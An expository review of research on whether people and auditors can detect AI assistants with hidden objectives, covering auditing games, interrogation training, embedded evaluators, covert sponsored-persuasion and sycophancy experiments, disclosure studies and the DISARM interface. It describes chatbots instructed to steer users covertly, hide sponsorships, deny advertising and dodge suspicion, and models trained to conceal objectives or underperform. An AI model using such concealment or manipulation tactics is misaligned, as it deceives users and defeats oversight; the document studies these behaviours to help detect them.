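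1. The researchers had 190 people play towards goals they assigned, and trained a model to predict the players' moves. It predicted 79% of moves in new data, compared with 45% for a rule that assumed everyone takes the shortest path.
2. They showed 300 other people the first four to eight moves of various agents and asked which goal each agent was heading for. With agents that made no effort to be readable, people were right only about 55–60% of the time, little better than guessing. The researchers had trained other agents with an extra reward for moves from which an observer would infer the right goal. People read these agents' goals significantly more accurately, especially when the training used the realistic model of human players.
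3. They paired 400 people with one of five kinds of agent for 30 games each. The most successful agent took into account what its partner would infer from its moves. It did significantly better than one that only predicted its partner's moves.

People in the second of these experiments had only two goals to choose between, knew what both were, and earned three cents for each right answer. They still did poorly unless the agent's training had made it readable. The traveller has to consider many more possible objectives, and nobody tells her what they are. The researchers also had good reason to make their agents readable, because the person and the agent shared a score. A booking company may earn more if its assistant's objective is hard to read, and replacing the extra reward with a penalty would push an agent in that direction.

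*Can you see how I learn?* (2025) examines what observers infer about agents that are still learning. In one task, a simulated assistive robot learns to push a box of medication across a table to a patient who has trouble reaching it. In the other, an agent learns to cross a grid, and the researchers added patches of dirt that earned it extra reward, partly to give observers visible milestones. Learning agents are hard for inverse reinforcement learning because an observer who assumes they act optimally will mistake their blunders for preferences. Similarly, if an assistant misreads a fare, a traveller could mistake the error for a preference.

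### What auditors can find with more access

Auditors can put a model in thousands of situations and, with enough access, examine its training data or internal activity. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the reward model that scored its answers, and to conceal that this was its objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it in an auditing game, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that in another auditing game, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, access to a model's inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

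Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They made 56 versions of an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. Some versions flattered the user, and others favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator questioned each version, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

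The success rate was 35.5% with only a chat interface and 58.0% with the best tool, which dropped the chat format and had the model continue many different text openings written by a helper model. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did less well than the best tool, and one meant to make the model more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models reported faults they did not have. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

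Flattery and self-promotion appeared in ordinary answers, and the investigator reliably found them by chatting. It rarely found a behaviour that appeared only with certain people. Some versions gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator usually discovered this only with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, in which the model wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic. A bias towards richer customers, like the one Wu and colleagues found, would be similarly hard for any single customer to discover.

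The investigator sometimes reached the wrong conclusion despite having good evidence. Some versions became peppier as a conversation went on, and the investigator mistook this for sycophancy even after reading summaries that described it directly. Someone trying to infer an objective has to think of the right explanation before any evidence can support it.

A booking site's customer is in a weaker position than the chat-only investigator, which knew there was something to find, could write the model's system prompt and had ten guesses. But a patient person or a newer model might investigate better than Claude Haiku 4.5.

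### Asking the model

The traveller could ask the assistant whether it has a hidden objective. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested whether training could make the answer more reliable. They gave GPT-4.1 four tasks, each with a secret objective in its system prompt and an instruction to keep it confidential. In one, the model had to book flights for conference visitors and secretly use only American Airlines, although its flights were far more expensive. When they later questioned the model without this training, it never admitted to a hidden objective.

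The researchers then trained another copy on 770 short exchanges about school subjects. In half of them the model gave a wrong answer, and in all of them it said truthfully, when asked, whether its answer had been right. The exchanges didn't mention hidden objectives. Afterwards, the model nearly always admitted to having a hidden objective when it had one, and falsely claimed to have one at most 1% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives caught with the share of admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions recovered 28–100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none from the ordinary model.

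The training made the model more honest about its instructions but no less likely to carry them out. One drawback was that compliance with system prompts that conflicted with a user's request fell from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well on objectives a model picked up in training, which it may be unable to put into words.

A commission instruction is the kind of objective they tested. The ordinary GPT-4.1 would deny having a secret objective whether or not it had one, so its denial should leave the traveller's suspicion unchanged. A denial from a model with this training would be strong evidence that it had none. But the traveller doesn't know whether her assistant has had the training, and a booking company that wants to hide its commissions has little reason to choose a model that admits to them.

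Li and colleagues also tried writing the start of the model's answer themselves, so that it had to continue from an admission. With Claude Sonnet 4, this recovered every detail of the hidden objectives. The technique worked less well once they gave the model an innocent cover story, which the model mentioned in nearly every interrogation. A customer using a chat window can't normally write the start of the model's answer. She also can't delete the operator's instruction to see what changes, look at the recommendations other customers get, or check her guess against the training data.

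### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have recently gained some of this access to the developers' models. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under earlier terms. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to block their review, though it removed nothing.

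Readers may still be unable to check the evaluators' conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about the speed of AI research rather than models' objectives, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to a House of Commons committee that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The public therefore has to judge METR by its competence and motives, much as it would any adviser. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

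OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar pilots in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them bear directly on what models learn to pursue:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert attempts to align or control them.
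- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised in September.

Access during training matters because a model's objectives can change as it trains. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for. Someone who tests only the finished model can't see when such a change began. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the most serious risks may arise while a company uses a model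 internally, often long before release.

These evaluators could eventually tell the traveller something about the model her assistant runs on, such as how strongly its training favoured approval over accuracy. They are less likely to find out about the commission, because the booking company has the agreement with the airlines and writes the system prompt. An auditor would need access to that company too.

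## Whether users notice when a chatbot is steering them

The AI investigator that Sheshadri and colleagues built had information that every model it questioned was hiding something. A traveller who asks a chatbot about flights to Lisbon doesn't have that information and is probably thinking about her holiday, so she is unlikely to look for a hidden incentive unless something in the conversation makes her suspicious.

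To detect steering, she has to notice that the assistant's answers lean in some direction and work out which direction it is. She can fail to protect herself in three ways:

- *Not noticing the lean.* She reads the assistant's praise for one airline as ordinary description.
- *Misattributing it.* She sees that the assistant keeps mentioning the airline, but thinks this is because the airline is popular.
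- *Approving of it.* She realises that the assistant is promoting the airline, or that it always agrees with her, and she doesn't mind.

If a user doesn't notice that an assistant is steering her towards a sponsored flight, she has no reason to correct for it. If she thinks the assistant favours the airline because it is popular, she knows the direction of the bias but may treat that popularity as a reason to choose the airline. If she approves of the steering, she may be right, since the sponsored flight is sometimes the best one, or she may not realise what she loses by it.

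### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read eBooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. A program picked a fifth of the books they saw, at random, to be "sponsored". Each participant used one of five shopping tools:

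- *Search.* An ordinary search page listed ten books at a time, with two unlabelled sponsored books at the top.
- *Neutral chatbot.* The chatbot showed five books for each request. The sponsored one came first, but all five had their original catalogue descriptions.
- *Persuading chatbot.* The researchers instructed the chatbot to push the sponsored book strongly and never to mention the sponsorship.
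- *Labelled chatbot.* This chatbot had the same instruction to persuade, but participants got a warning that it would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside them.
- *Concealing chatbot.* The researchers told this one to persuade without arousing suspicion, for example by keeping its descriptions of all five books to a similar length.

Each chatbot ran on one of five leading language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the researchers found no significant differences between the models.

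They measured whether participants chose a sponsored book and whether they would keep their book or swap it for $1 in cash. They also asked whether participants had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, which books the tool had favoured. The table shows the results for choice and detection, in per cent.

| | Search | Neutral chatbot | Persuading chatbot | Labelled chatbot | Concealing chatbot |
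|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a sponsored book | 22.4 | 26.8 | 61.2 | 55.5 | 40.7 |
| Noticed any bias | 11.7 | 10.7 | 22.3 | 39.9 | 14.6 |
| Accuracy in naming sponsored books, among those who noticed bias | 24.4 | 37.6 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 68.0 |
| Accuracy among all participants | 2.9 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 35.1 | 9.5 |

Accuracy here is the share of the books a participant named that really were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

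People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Those who used search or the neutral chatbot did so at rates not far above that, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Conversation alone did not steer people much, but instructing the chatbot to persuade them more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book.

Most people who used the persuading chatbot did not notice that it was steering them. Those who did usually named the right book, so the main difficulty was becoming suspicious. But naming the book is only part of working out the chatbot's incentive. The researchers asked which books it favoured but not why, so some participants who named the right one may have thought it was promoting a bestseller.

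A few people also reported bias when they used search or the neutral chatbot. They named the sponsored books only a little more accurately than guessing would, so many of these reports were probably false alarms. A conversation that seems perfectly fair should hardly reassure a shopper. Suppose she thinks her chatbot is equally likely to be the neutral one or the persuading one. If she notices bias, the probability that it is persuading her rises to 68% (odds of 22.3 to 10.7). If she notices none, it falls only to 47% (odds of 77.7 to 89.3). With the concealing chatbot in place of the persuading one, the probabilities are 58% and 49%.

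The results for the labelled chatbot are harder to interpret. Salvi and colleagues had warned everyone in this group, yet 60% reported no bias. The researchers suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to what the chatbot was telling them. Some participants may also have noticed the promotion but approved of it, and so not considered it "bias", because the chatbot had been open about it. The researchers can't tell these participants from those who failed to notice the promotion, since both would report no bias. The chatbot sometimes encouraged approval by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

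The share who chose a sponsored book was about 6 percentage points lower with the label, a difference that could be due to chance. But the margin of error allows for a reduction of up to 15 points, so the label may have had a moderate effect.

### Changing one's mind afterwards

Participants who had used the persuading chatbot did not differ significantly from the others in their willingness to keep their books. Between 30% and 39% of each group turned down the dollar. Participants also rated the persuading chatbot as highly as the neutral one (both scored 4.16 out of 5 for overall experience), so dissatisfaction could not have alerted them to the steering.

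The researchers then told everyone about the sponsorship, identified the sponsored books and offered the dollar again. In the persuading group, the share who kept their book fell from 37.6% to 32.4%. The drop was about the same in the labelled and concealing groups, smaller in the neutral group (3.2 points) and not significant in the search group. These percentages include people who had already taken the dollar. Of the roughly 150 people in the persuading group who had kept their book, 26, or about one in six, now took the cash, while five people switched the other way.

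Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people, because those who had merely gone along with it would have abandoned their choice more readily. A simpler possible explanation is that people who learned of the steering kept their book because they had lost little by it. All five books matched the shopper's request, and sponsorship was assigned at random, so the sponsored book was probably about as good as the others. A traveller who discovered that she had paid €190 too much for a flight might react more strongly.

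### What gives persuasion away

Salvi and colleagues also examined how the chatbots steered people. Three language models labelled the tactics in each book description, and the researchers counted a tactic only if all three agreed. The persuading chatbot used superlatives and emotional language more often for sponsored books than for others (a difference of 96 percentage points). It also tied sponsored books to the shopper's tastes more often (65 points). It was more likely to attach warnings or reservations to the other books (55 points) and to describe them flatly (42 points). Outright falsehoods about sponsored books were rare.

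People were most likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot had raised doubts about the others or said little in their favour. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these tactics may not have caused the choices. If they did, they help explain why so few people noticed the steering. A shopper can recognise gushing praise from the wording alone, but she can only tell that a description leaves out a book's attractions if she already knows what they are.

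The concealing chatbot used most of these tactics less. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 29 words longer than its descriptions of others, compared with 67 for the persuading chatbot, and it almost never described other books flatly. Its sales of sponsored books were lower as a result, but still 14 points higher than the neutral chatbot's, and people did not report bias significantly more often than they did with the neutral one. An operator worried about its reputation might accept the lower sales to avoid suspicion.

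A suspicious shopper could check for steering by comparing the length and warmth of the five descriptions. That would have worked fairly well against the persuading chatbot and less well against the concealing one. A traveller whose assistant recommends a single flight could not do this, because she has only one description.

### Brands that look like references

People can miss advertising in a chatbot's reply even when they see the product's name. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot for about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter, thinking they were assessing its personality. Some used an ordinary chatbot, and others used one that worked products into its replies, chosen to fit the topic and a profile it had built from the conversation. It advertised about eight times per conversation on average. One version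 added a small "Sponsored" link below each reply that contained an ad.

Between 67% and 88% of participants in each group shown advertising noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertisements. One participant noticed mentions of the online course providers Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed the chatbot had chosen them as "popular and trustable sources". Others mistook the advertisers' links for references, which made the replies seem better researched.

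Their mistake was reasonable, since a chatbot with no sponsor might well recommend Coursera. But it led them to trust the chatbot more because of something that should have made them wary. Of the six versions tested, the one based on GPT-4o with unlabelled ads got the highest ratings for credibility and helpfulness. Each version had only about 30 users, so its lead over the version without ads is weak evidence that the ads improved people's opinion of the chatbot, and better evidence that they did no obvious damage while people didn't know about them.

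About half of the participants shown the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it, and at most four clicked on it. Tang and colleagues report in their introduction that 49% of participants noticed no ads despite a disclosure, but this seems to be the share who missed the link. Some of them may still have recognised an ad from the text.

Ads were easier to recognise where they didn't belong. Several participants objected when product links appeared in their cover letters, and one complained that the chatbot had written the design tool Canva into a description of the applicant's hobbies. A hotel in a travel itinerary would not stand out in this way, and a travel assistant has a natural reason to name an airline in every answer.

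About 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertising or told it to stop, far more than clicked the link. One participant reported that the chatbot at first denied being paid to advertise, much as GPT-4.1 denied having hidden objectives in tests by Li and colleagues.

### Money advice and personal advice

People may be quicker to suspect an ulterior motive when spending money than when asking about their feelings. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 2025) gave 233 people imaginary problems to discuss with GPT-4o. Some had to choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or an online clothes shop, while others had to deal with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend or criticism at work. Each problem came with one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product with a hidden subscription or blaming oneself.

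Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. One version of the model tried to help them. Another had a hidden objective, which awarded it 100 points for steering a person to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the good one. A third had the same objective plus a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency. The researchers counted the participants who mentioned ulterior motives in their comments, but did not ask whether they suspected any. The table shows percentages.

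| | Helpful agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: switched to a harmful option | 28.3 | 61.4 | 59.6 |
| Money: mentioned ulterior motives | 0 | 13.2 | 28.9 |
| Emotions: switched to a harmful option | 12.8 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Emotions: mentioned ulterior motives | 2.5 | 8.1 | 9.7 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different rates for money, including 35.8% for the helpful agent.

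The difference between financial and emotional problems is clear only for the agent with tactics. For the agent with just a hidden objective, 13.2% and 8.1% are about five and three people. The true percentages could be higher, since participants may have had suspicions they didn't write down. Still, most people who talked to either manipulative agent called it helpful (76% to 87%, depending on the agent and the type of problem).

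Sabour and colleagues infer that the influence was better hidden in emotional conversations. Participants may also have had a ready explanation for bad shopping advice, because people know that companies want to sell things. It is less obvious who would gain from telling someone to avoid a friend after a quarrel. A company that profits when people spend more time with its chatbot could gain, but a user would have to think of that motive.

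The list of tactics did not make the agent more harmful, but in the money problems, more people mentioned ulterior motives when the agent had the list. The groups were small, so this difference may be due to chance, though it fits the book experiment, where the more conspicuous persuasion was easier to notice.

Steering can also change what people believe, even when they buy nothing. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in Britain and the United States asked GPT-4o for everyday advice about topics such as careers, money, privacy and relationships. Before and after the conversation, each participant rated a relevant statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). In some conversations the model had a harmful hidden incentive, such as encouraging overwork, getting the user to reveal private details or promoting sponsored options.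 In others it had a benign one, such as encouraging rest or pointing out cheaper alternatives, and in the rest it had none.

Harmful incentives moved people's ratings about 10 points in the intended direction. Benign incentives barely moved them, perhaps because participants already agreed with what the model was encouraging. Without an incentive, the average change was −0.5 points when the model knew personal details about the participant and 3.5 when it didn't. Knowing these details did not significantly change the effect of a hidden incentive.

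Watching for changes in her own opinions would probably tell a user very little about whether she is being influenced in this way, because individual ratings varied widely in every group, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. Suppose the changes in each group follow a bell curve, and she starts out thinking her assistant is equally likely to have a harmful incentive or none. If her rating moves 10 points in the direction a harmful incentive would push it, her suspicion should rise only from 50% to 52%. Even a 30-point change should raise it only to about 61%, because honest conversations sometimes change people's minds that much too.

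The conversation contains somewhat more information. Shen and colleagues gave four language models the transcripts and each participant's initial rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. The models could therefore partly predict how participants' opinions changed, but that is different from telling whether a hidden incentive caused the change.

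### Agreement that nobody paid for

A user who knows that chatbots carry advertising can at least look for a brand. Sycophancy is harder to notice because the chatbot is only repeating the user's own opinion. To see that it has agreed with her mistake, she would need to know that it was a mistake, in which case she probably would not have made it.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested whether users notice when a chatbot is steering them. They asked 24 people new to machine learning to fix two programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each program, such as failing to shuffle the data. Participants used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other.

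Both chatbots used a hidden first step in which a language model read the conversation and identified the participant's misconceptions. The sycophantic chatbot then supported those misconceptions, and the other corrected them. The researchers wanted the two to behave alike when a participant had no misconceptions. The chatbots therefore differed mainly when participants were wrong, which was also when participants were least able to judge the answer.

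With the sycophantic chatbot, participants corrected fewer of their misconceptions, spent more time following unhelpful advice and ended up with significantly worse programs. Yet 71% said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots, and they rated the two equally on qualities such as helpfulness and reliability. In a group of 24, small differences in ratings would be hard to detect. But the participants had used both chatbots and could compare them, an advantage most users lack.

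People may also notice a chatbot's warmth and still think its judgement is fair. In experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, people talked to chatbots about personal conflicts, and some of the chatbots flattered them by taking their side. Participants called the flattering answers objective about as often as the others. People in a quarrel usually think they have a good case, so they may notice that a chatbot agrees with them but attribute the agreement to the merits of their case.

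Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths showed in February 2026 how agreement can mislead even someone who reasons well. In a version of a classic psychological task, 557 participants tried to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers with help from an AI system. They found the rule about five times as often when the system gave them random examples of it as when they used an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot also made them overconfident.

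An invented example shows why this happens. Suppose a person sees 2, 4, 6 and guesses that the rule is "numbers that go up by two", when the real rule is any rising numbers. Suppose also that only one in ten sets of rising numbers goes up by two. If the system picks examples of the real rule at random, each has a 90% chance of proving her wrong. An agreeable system might instead offer 8, 10, 12, which fits both her guess and the real rule. If she believes the example was picked at random, she will think it ten times more likely under her guess than under the real rule. Her confidence in her guess will rise from 50% to 91%, and a second such example will raise it to 99%.

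The examples are true and her arithmetic is correct, but she is mistaken about how the system chose the examples. Because it picked them to match her guess, she would have seen them under either rule, so they should not have changed her confidence. A vigilant listener discounts a salesman's selective truths for the same reason, but she can do so only if she suspects he is being selective.

Other users recognise sycophancy and approve of it. Participants in the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues seem to have done this, as they tended to find the more sycophantic advisers less manipulative. Approval may be harmless when someone wants encouragement before a job interview. It is riskier when a traveller wants to know whether forty minutes is long enough to change planes, because she may welcome the chatbot's agreement without realising that it is not evidence that she has enough time.

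### How far the experiments apply

Participants might have noticed more if they had known what to look for. Tang and colleagues told people the study was about chatbots' personalities, and Sabour and colleagues presented their experiment as a study of personalised assistance. People may also be less suspicious of a university's chatbot than of one on a shop's website. But many real users get no warning either, so they are in a similar position to these participants.

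Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed in advance to take part in studies that might deceive them, and three quarters used AI assistants at least a few times a week, so the book buyers were not especially naive. The researchers expect people to get better at detecting steering as the public learns more about AI persuasion. Their results with a labelled chatbot suggest that a warning helps people notice bias, though most of those who were warned still reported none.

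The low stakes are a more serious limitation. Most of the book buyers preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen, before they knew anything about the sponsorship. People who care so little about a choice have little reason to examine the advice behind it. The money and emotional problems were imaginary, and Shen and colleagues deliberately avoided extreme harms. Someone buying a house would presumably ask more questions and consult more sources. That would help her notice a chatbot praising one option too warmly, but it would help less if the chatbot left out options she had never heard of. None of these experiments shows how much the extra effort would help overall with an expensive purchase.

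The researchers gave most of the chatbots forceful instructions to steer people. The persuading chatbot's instructions said that users had consented to deception, which may have made the models more likely to comply, though a dishonest operator could write the same sentence. Tang and colleagues had their chatbot advertise in every reply where a product was even slightly relevant, which probably made the ads easier to notice than occasional ones. These experiments therefore show how well people detect steering when an operator wants it, not how often operators want it. The neutral bookselling chatbot had little effect on people's choices, and GPT-4o had little effect on beliefs when it had no hidden incentive.

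Sycophancy is different because a chatbot can be sycophantic without being told to. Bo and colleagues prompted their chatbot to support people's misconceptions. But in the number-rule experiment, an ordinary chatbot with no instruction to agree hindered people about as much as one told to be sycophantic.

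## What changes when users are told about the incentive

Most people who used the persuading bookshop chatbot never noticed that it was steering them. Disclosure, which means telling users that an incentive exists, would make the second premise of the argument true, since users would no longer have to discover the incentive themselves. It would still be unclear whether knowing about the incentive helps them.

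Regulators have used disclosure for decades to address conflicts of interest among human advisers. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) observe that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure, and some require only disclosure. The American Medical Association, for example, requires doctors to tell patients about any fee for referring them to a clinical trial.

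### When human advisers admit a conflict

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The 147 participants, all students, acted as either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, and then made their own estimate. Estimators earned more the closer they came to the true value.

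Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was too high, and half of their estimators received a note disclosing this incentive. The jars held $18.16 on average. The table shows averages in dollars.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | 15.62 | 16.79 | 16.95 |
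| Adviser's suggestion | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | 1.64 | 1.59 | 1.25 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by $4. Estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more than before, so their errors grew. Cain and colleagues suggest the advice got worse because advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discounting they expect, and may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

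The estimators' losses are less certain than the advisers' exaggeration. The drop in their earnings narrowly missed statistical significance. When they knew about the conflict, their average estimate was almost exactly right, and the harm shows only in their errors on individual jars. The average was accurate because students tended to undervalue the jars and inflated advice sometimes corrected for that.

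A second experiment, later included in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), asked people to estimate the prices of houses, which they could value better. The four houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested $236,000 when their incentive was secret and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. Sah later repeated this experiment and again found that disclosure made the advice more biased. Disclosure had little or no detectable effect on the estimators' own estimates, but across the two experiments combined, estimators earned less with disclosure than without it.

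Advisers don't always respond this way. In *The paradox of disclosure*, Sah (2023) reports that disclosure improved the advice of professionals whose norms put clients first and worsened it where the norms favoured profit. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy argue that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

A language model could learn to exaggerate after a disclosure, though probably not because it feels less guilty. Suppose a booking site trains its assistant on completed bookings, and a new law then requires the site to disclose its commissions. If travellers give the recommendations less weight, further training will favour whatever wording wins the bookings back, even if nobody at the company intends this.

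### Distrusting the advice and taking it anyway

Disclosure can also make people more likely to follow advice even as they trust it less. In experiments for *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain), people chose between two dice lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers would win a prize only if the chooser took the worse lottery. When these advisers recommended it, 52% of choosers complied if the prize was not disclosed and 81% if it was, although choosers reported trusting the advice less after disclosure.

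The choosers felt awkward about implying that the adviser was corrupt and about denying the adviser a prize they now knew about. Both pressures depend on the adviser's presence. Sah reports that compliance fell from 84% to 52% when a third party disclosed the conflict instead of the adviser, and from 88% to 50% when choosers could change their minds after the adviser had left.

A traveller alone with a chatbot has less reason to worry about giving offence, so this harm may be smaller with AI. None of these experiments tested that, and some people are polite to chatbots.

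Some disclosures increase trust. Sah describes a study in which about 450 men watched an actor playing a surgeon explain two treatments for prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted a bias towards surgery, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% when the surgeon did not, apparently because the admission made the surgeon seem more expert. In another study, a bold statement that a company had paid for a blog post made the post more persuasive. Fewer than half of the readers who saw the statement remembered it. Among readers who saw the disclosure, those who had to write down their thoughts about it found the post less persuasive than the others did, but often no less persuasive than readers who saw no disclosure.

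Even a carefully designed disclosure may not change people's trust or behaviour. In a randomised trial with about 1,900 patients, the Cleveland Clinic sent some of them a letter before their appointment disclosing their doctor's financial ties to industry, which were worth $20,000 or more, and explaining the risks and benefits of such ties. Afterwards, 57% of the patients who were sent the letter knew about the ties. Patients who were sent the letter trusted their doctor as much as the other patients did, and kept their appointments just as often.

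In other cases, people discount good advice. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments with 1,766 people in which advisers gave high-quality advice but had to disclose a conflict of interest. Participants thought worse of the advisers, even when the advice went against the adviser's own interest. A rational listener of the kind Oktar and colleagues describe would find such advice especially convincing.

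These mistakes all happen because a disclosure gives people a fact without showing them how to use it. As Loewenstein and colleagues point out, a client needs some idea of how advisers behave before she can work out how a commission affects their advice. A traveller who reads that a site "may earn commission" would have to guess whether this adds €5 or €200 to the fare she pays.

### An interface that exposes manipulation

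Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tried to give users that missing explanation during the conversation. Their interface, DISARM, overlays an ordinary chat window. It identifies manipulative passages in the chatbot's replies and links them to the chatbot's hidden incentives.

An early version had a panel beside the chat with a running list of everything the chatbot had done. Twelve people tried it, and most ignored the panel because it held too much information. The final version works in layers:

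- *A notice.* After the chatbot's third reply, a message in the middle of the screen warns the user that the chatbot could be manipulative. It names the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social) and marks earlier replies that also used some. A short tutorial follows.
- *Tags.* From then on, a small tag with the kind of pressure appears under every manipulative reply.
- *Scans.* If the user clicks on a reply, DISARM highlights the manipulative phrase, names the tactic, and explains how it may be affecting her and which hidden incentive it may serve.
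- *A summary.* A report modelled on a nutrition label lists the share of manipulative replies, the tactics and the incentives. It also describes what a healthier assistant would have done. The user can open it at any time and sees it again at the end.

The researchers tested DISARM on 488 people in the United States. Participants first rated how true they thought eight statements were, from 0 to 100. Each then chose a topic to discuss from those whose statements they believed least and were least sure about. The researchers instructed the chatbot, which was built on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to push participants towards a harmful aim without revealing it. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might encourage risky decisions. It could use 17 tactics, such as flattery and false scarcity. Everyone sent the same chatbot seven to ten messages, but only 238 participants had DISARM.

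Participants' ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. The 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the effect is clearly real, and it did not vary detectably between topics. Some of the movement in both groups may have had nothing to do with the chatbot, because the researchers had selected low ratings, and people who give an unusually low rating once tend to give a higher one the next time. That would affect both groups equally, so it can't explain the difference.

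The table shows how participants rated the chatbot and its advice on scales from 1 to 7 before the researchers revealed the hidden aim. The last column gives the differences in standard deviations to make them comparable.

| | Without DISARM | With DISARM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | −0.85 |
| It had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | −0.84 |
| It is reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 | −0.78 |
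| The advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 | +0.67 |
| The chatbot is capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | −0.52 |
| I plan to act on at least some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 | −0.52 |

Participants with DISARM lowered their opinion of the chatbot's motives more than their opinion of its ability, as they should have. Their intention to act on its advice also fell less than their trust in its motives. This may be a milder version of the dice result, where people followed advice they distrusted. It may also be sensible, because a manipulative adviser can still make some good suggestions and the question covered only "some" of the advice.

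After the conversation, the researchers told everyone about the hidden aim and asked again about their intention to act on the advice. In the group without DISARM, this intention fell from 4.24 to 3.63, still above the 3.23 that the DISARM group had reported before the explanation. Learning about the aim afterwards therefore seems to have had less effect than learning about it during the conversation, though DISARM also gave people much more detail. The researchers did not ask participants to rate the original statement again, so it is unknown whether the late explanation reversed the change in their beliefs.

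Trust in AI assistants in general also fell in both groups. Participants' comfort with acting on an assistant's advice without checking it, for instance, fell from 3.29 to 2.99 without DISARM and from 3.47 to 3.07 with it. Belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind fell significantly only in the DISARM group, from 4.61 to 4.18. Smith and colleagues attribute the general decline to contact with a manipulative chatbot. But they measured it after telling everyone about the manipulation, so that disclosure may have caused the decline in the group without DISARM.

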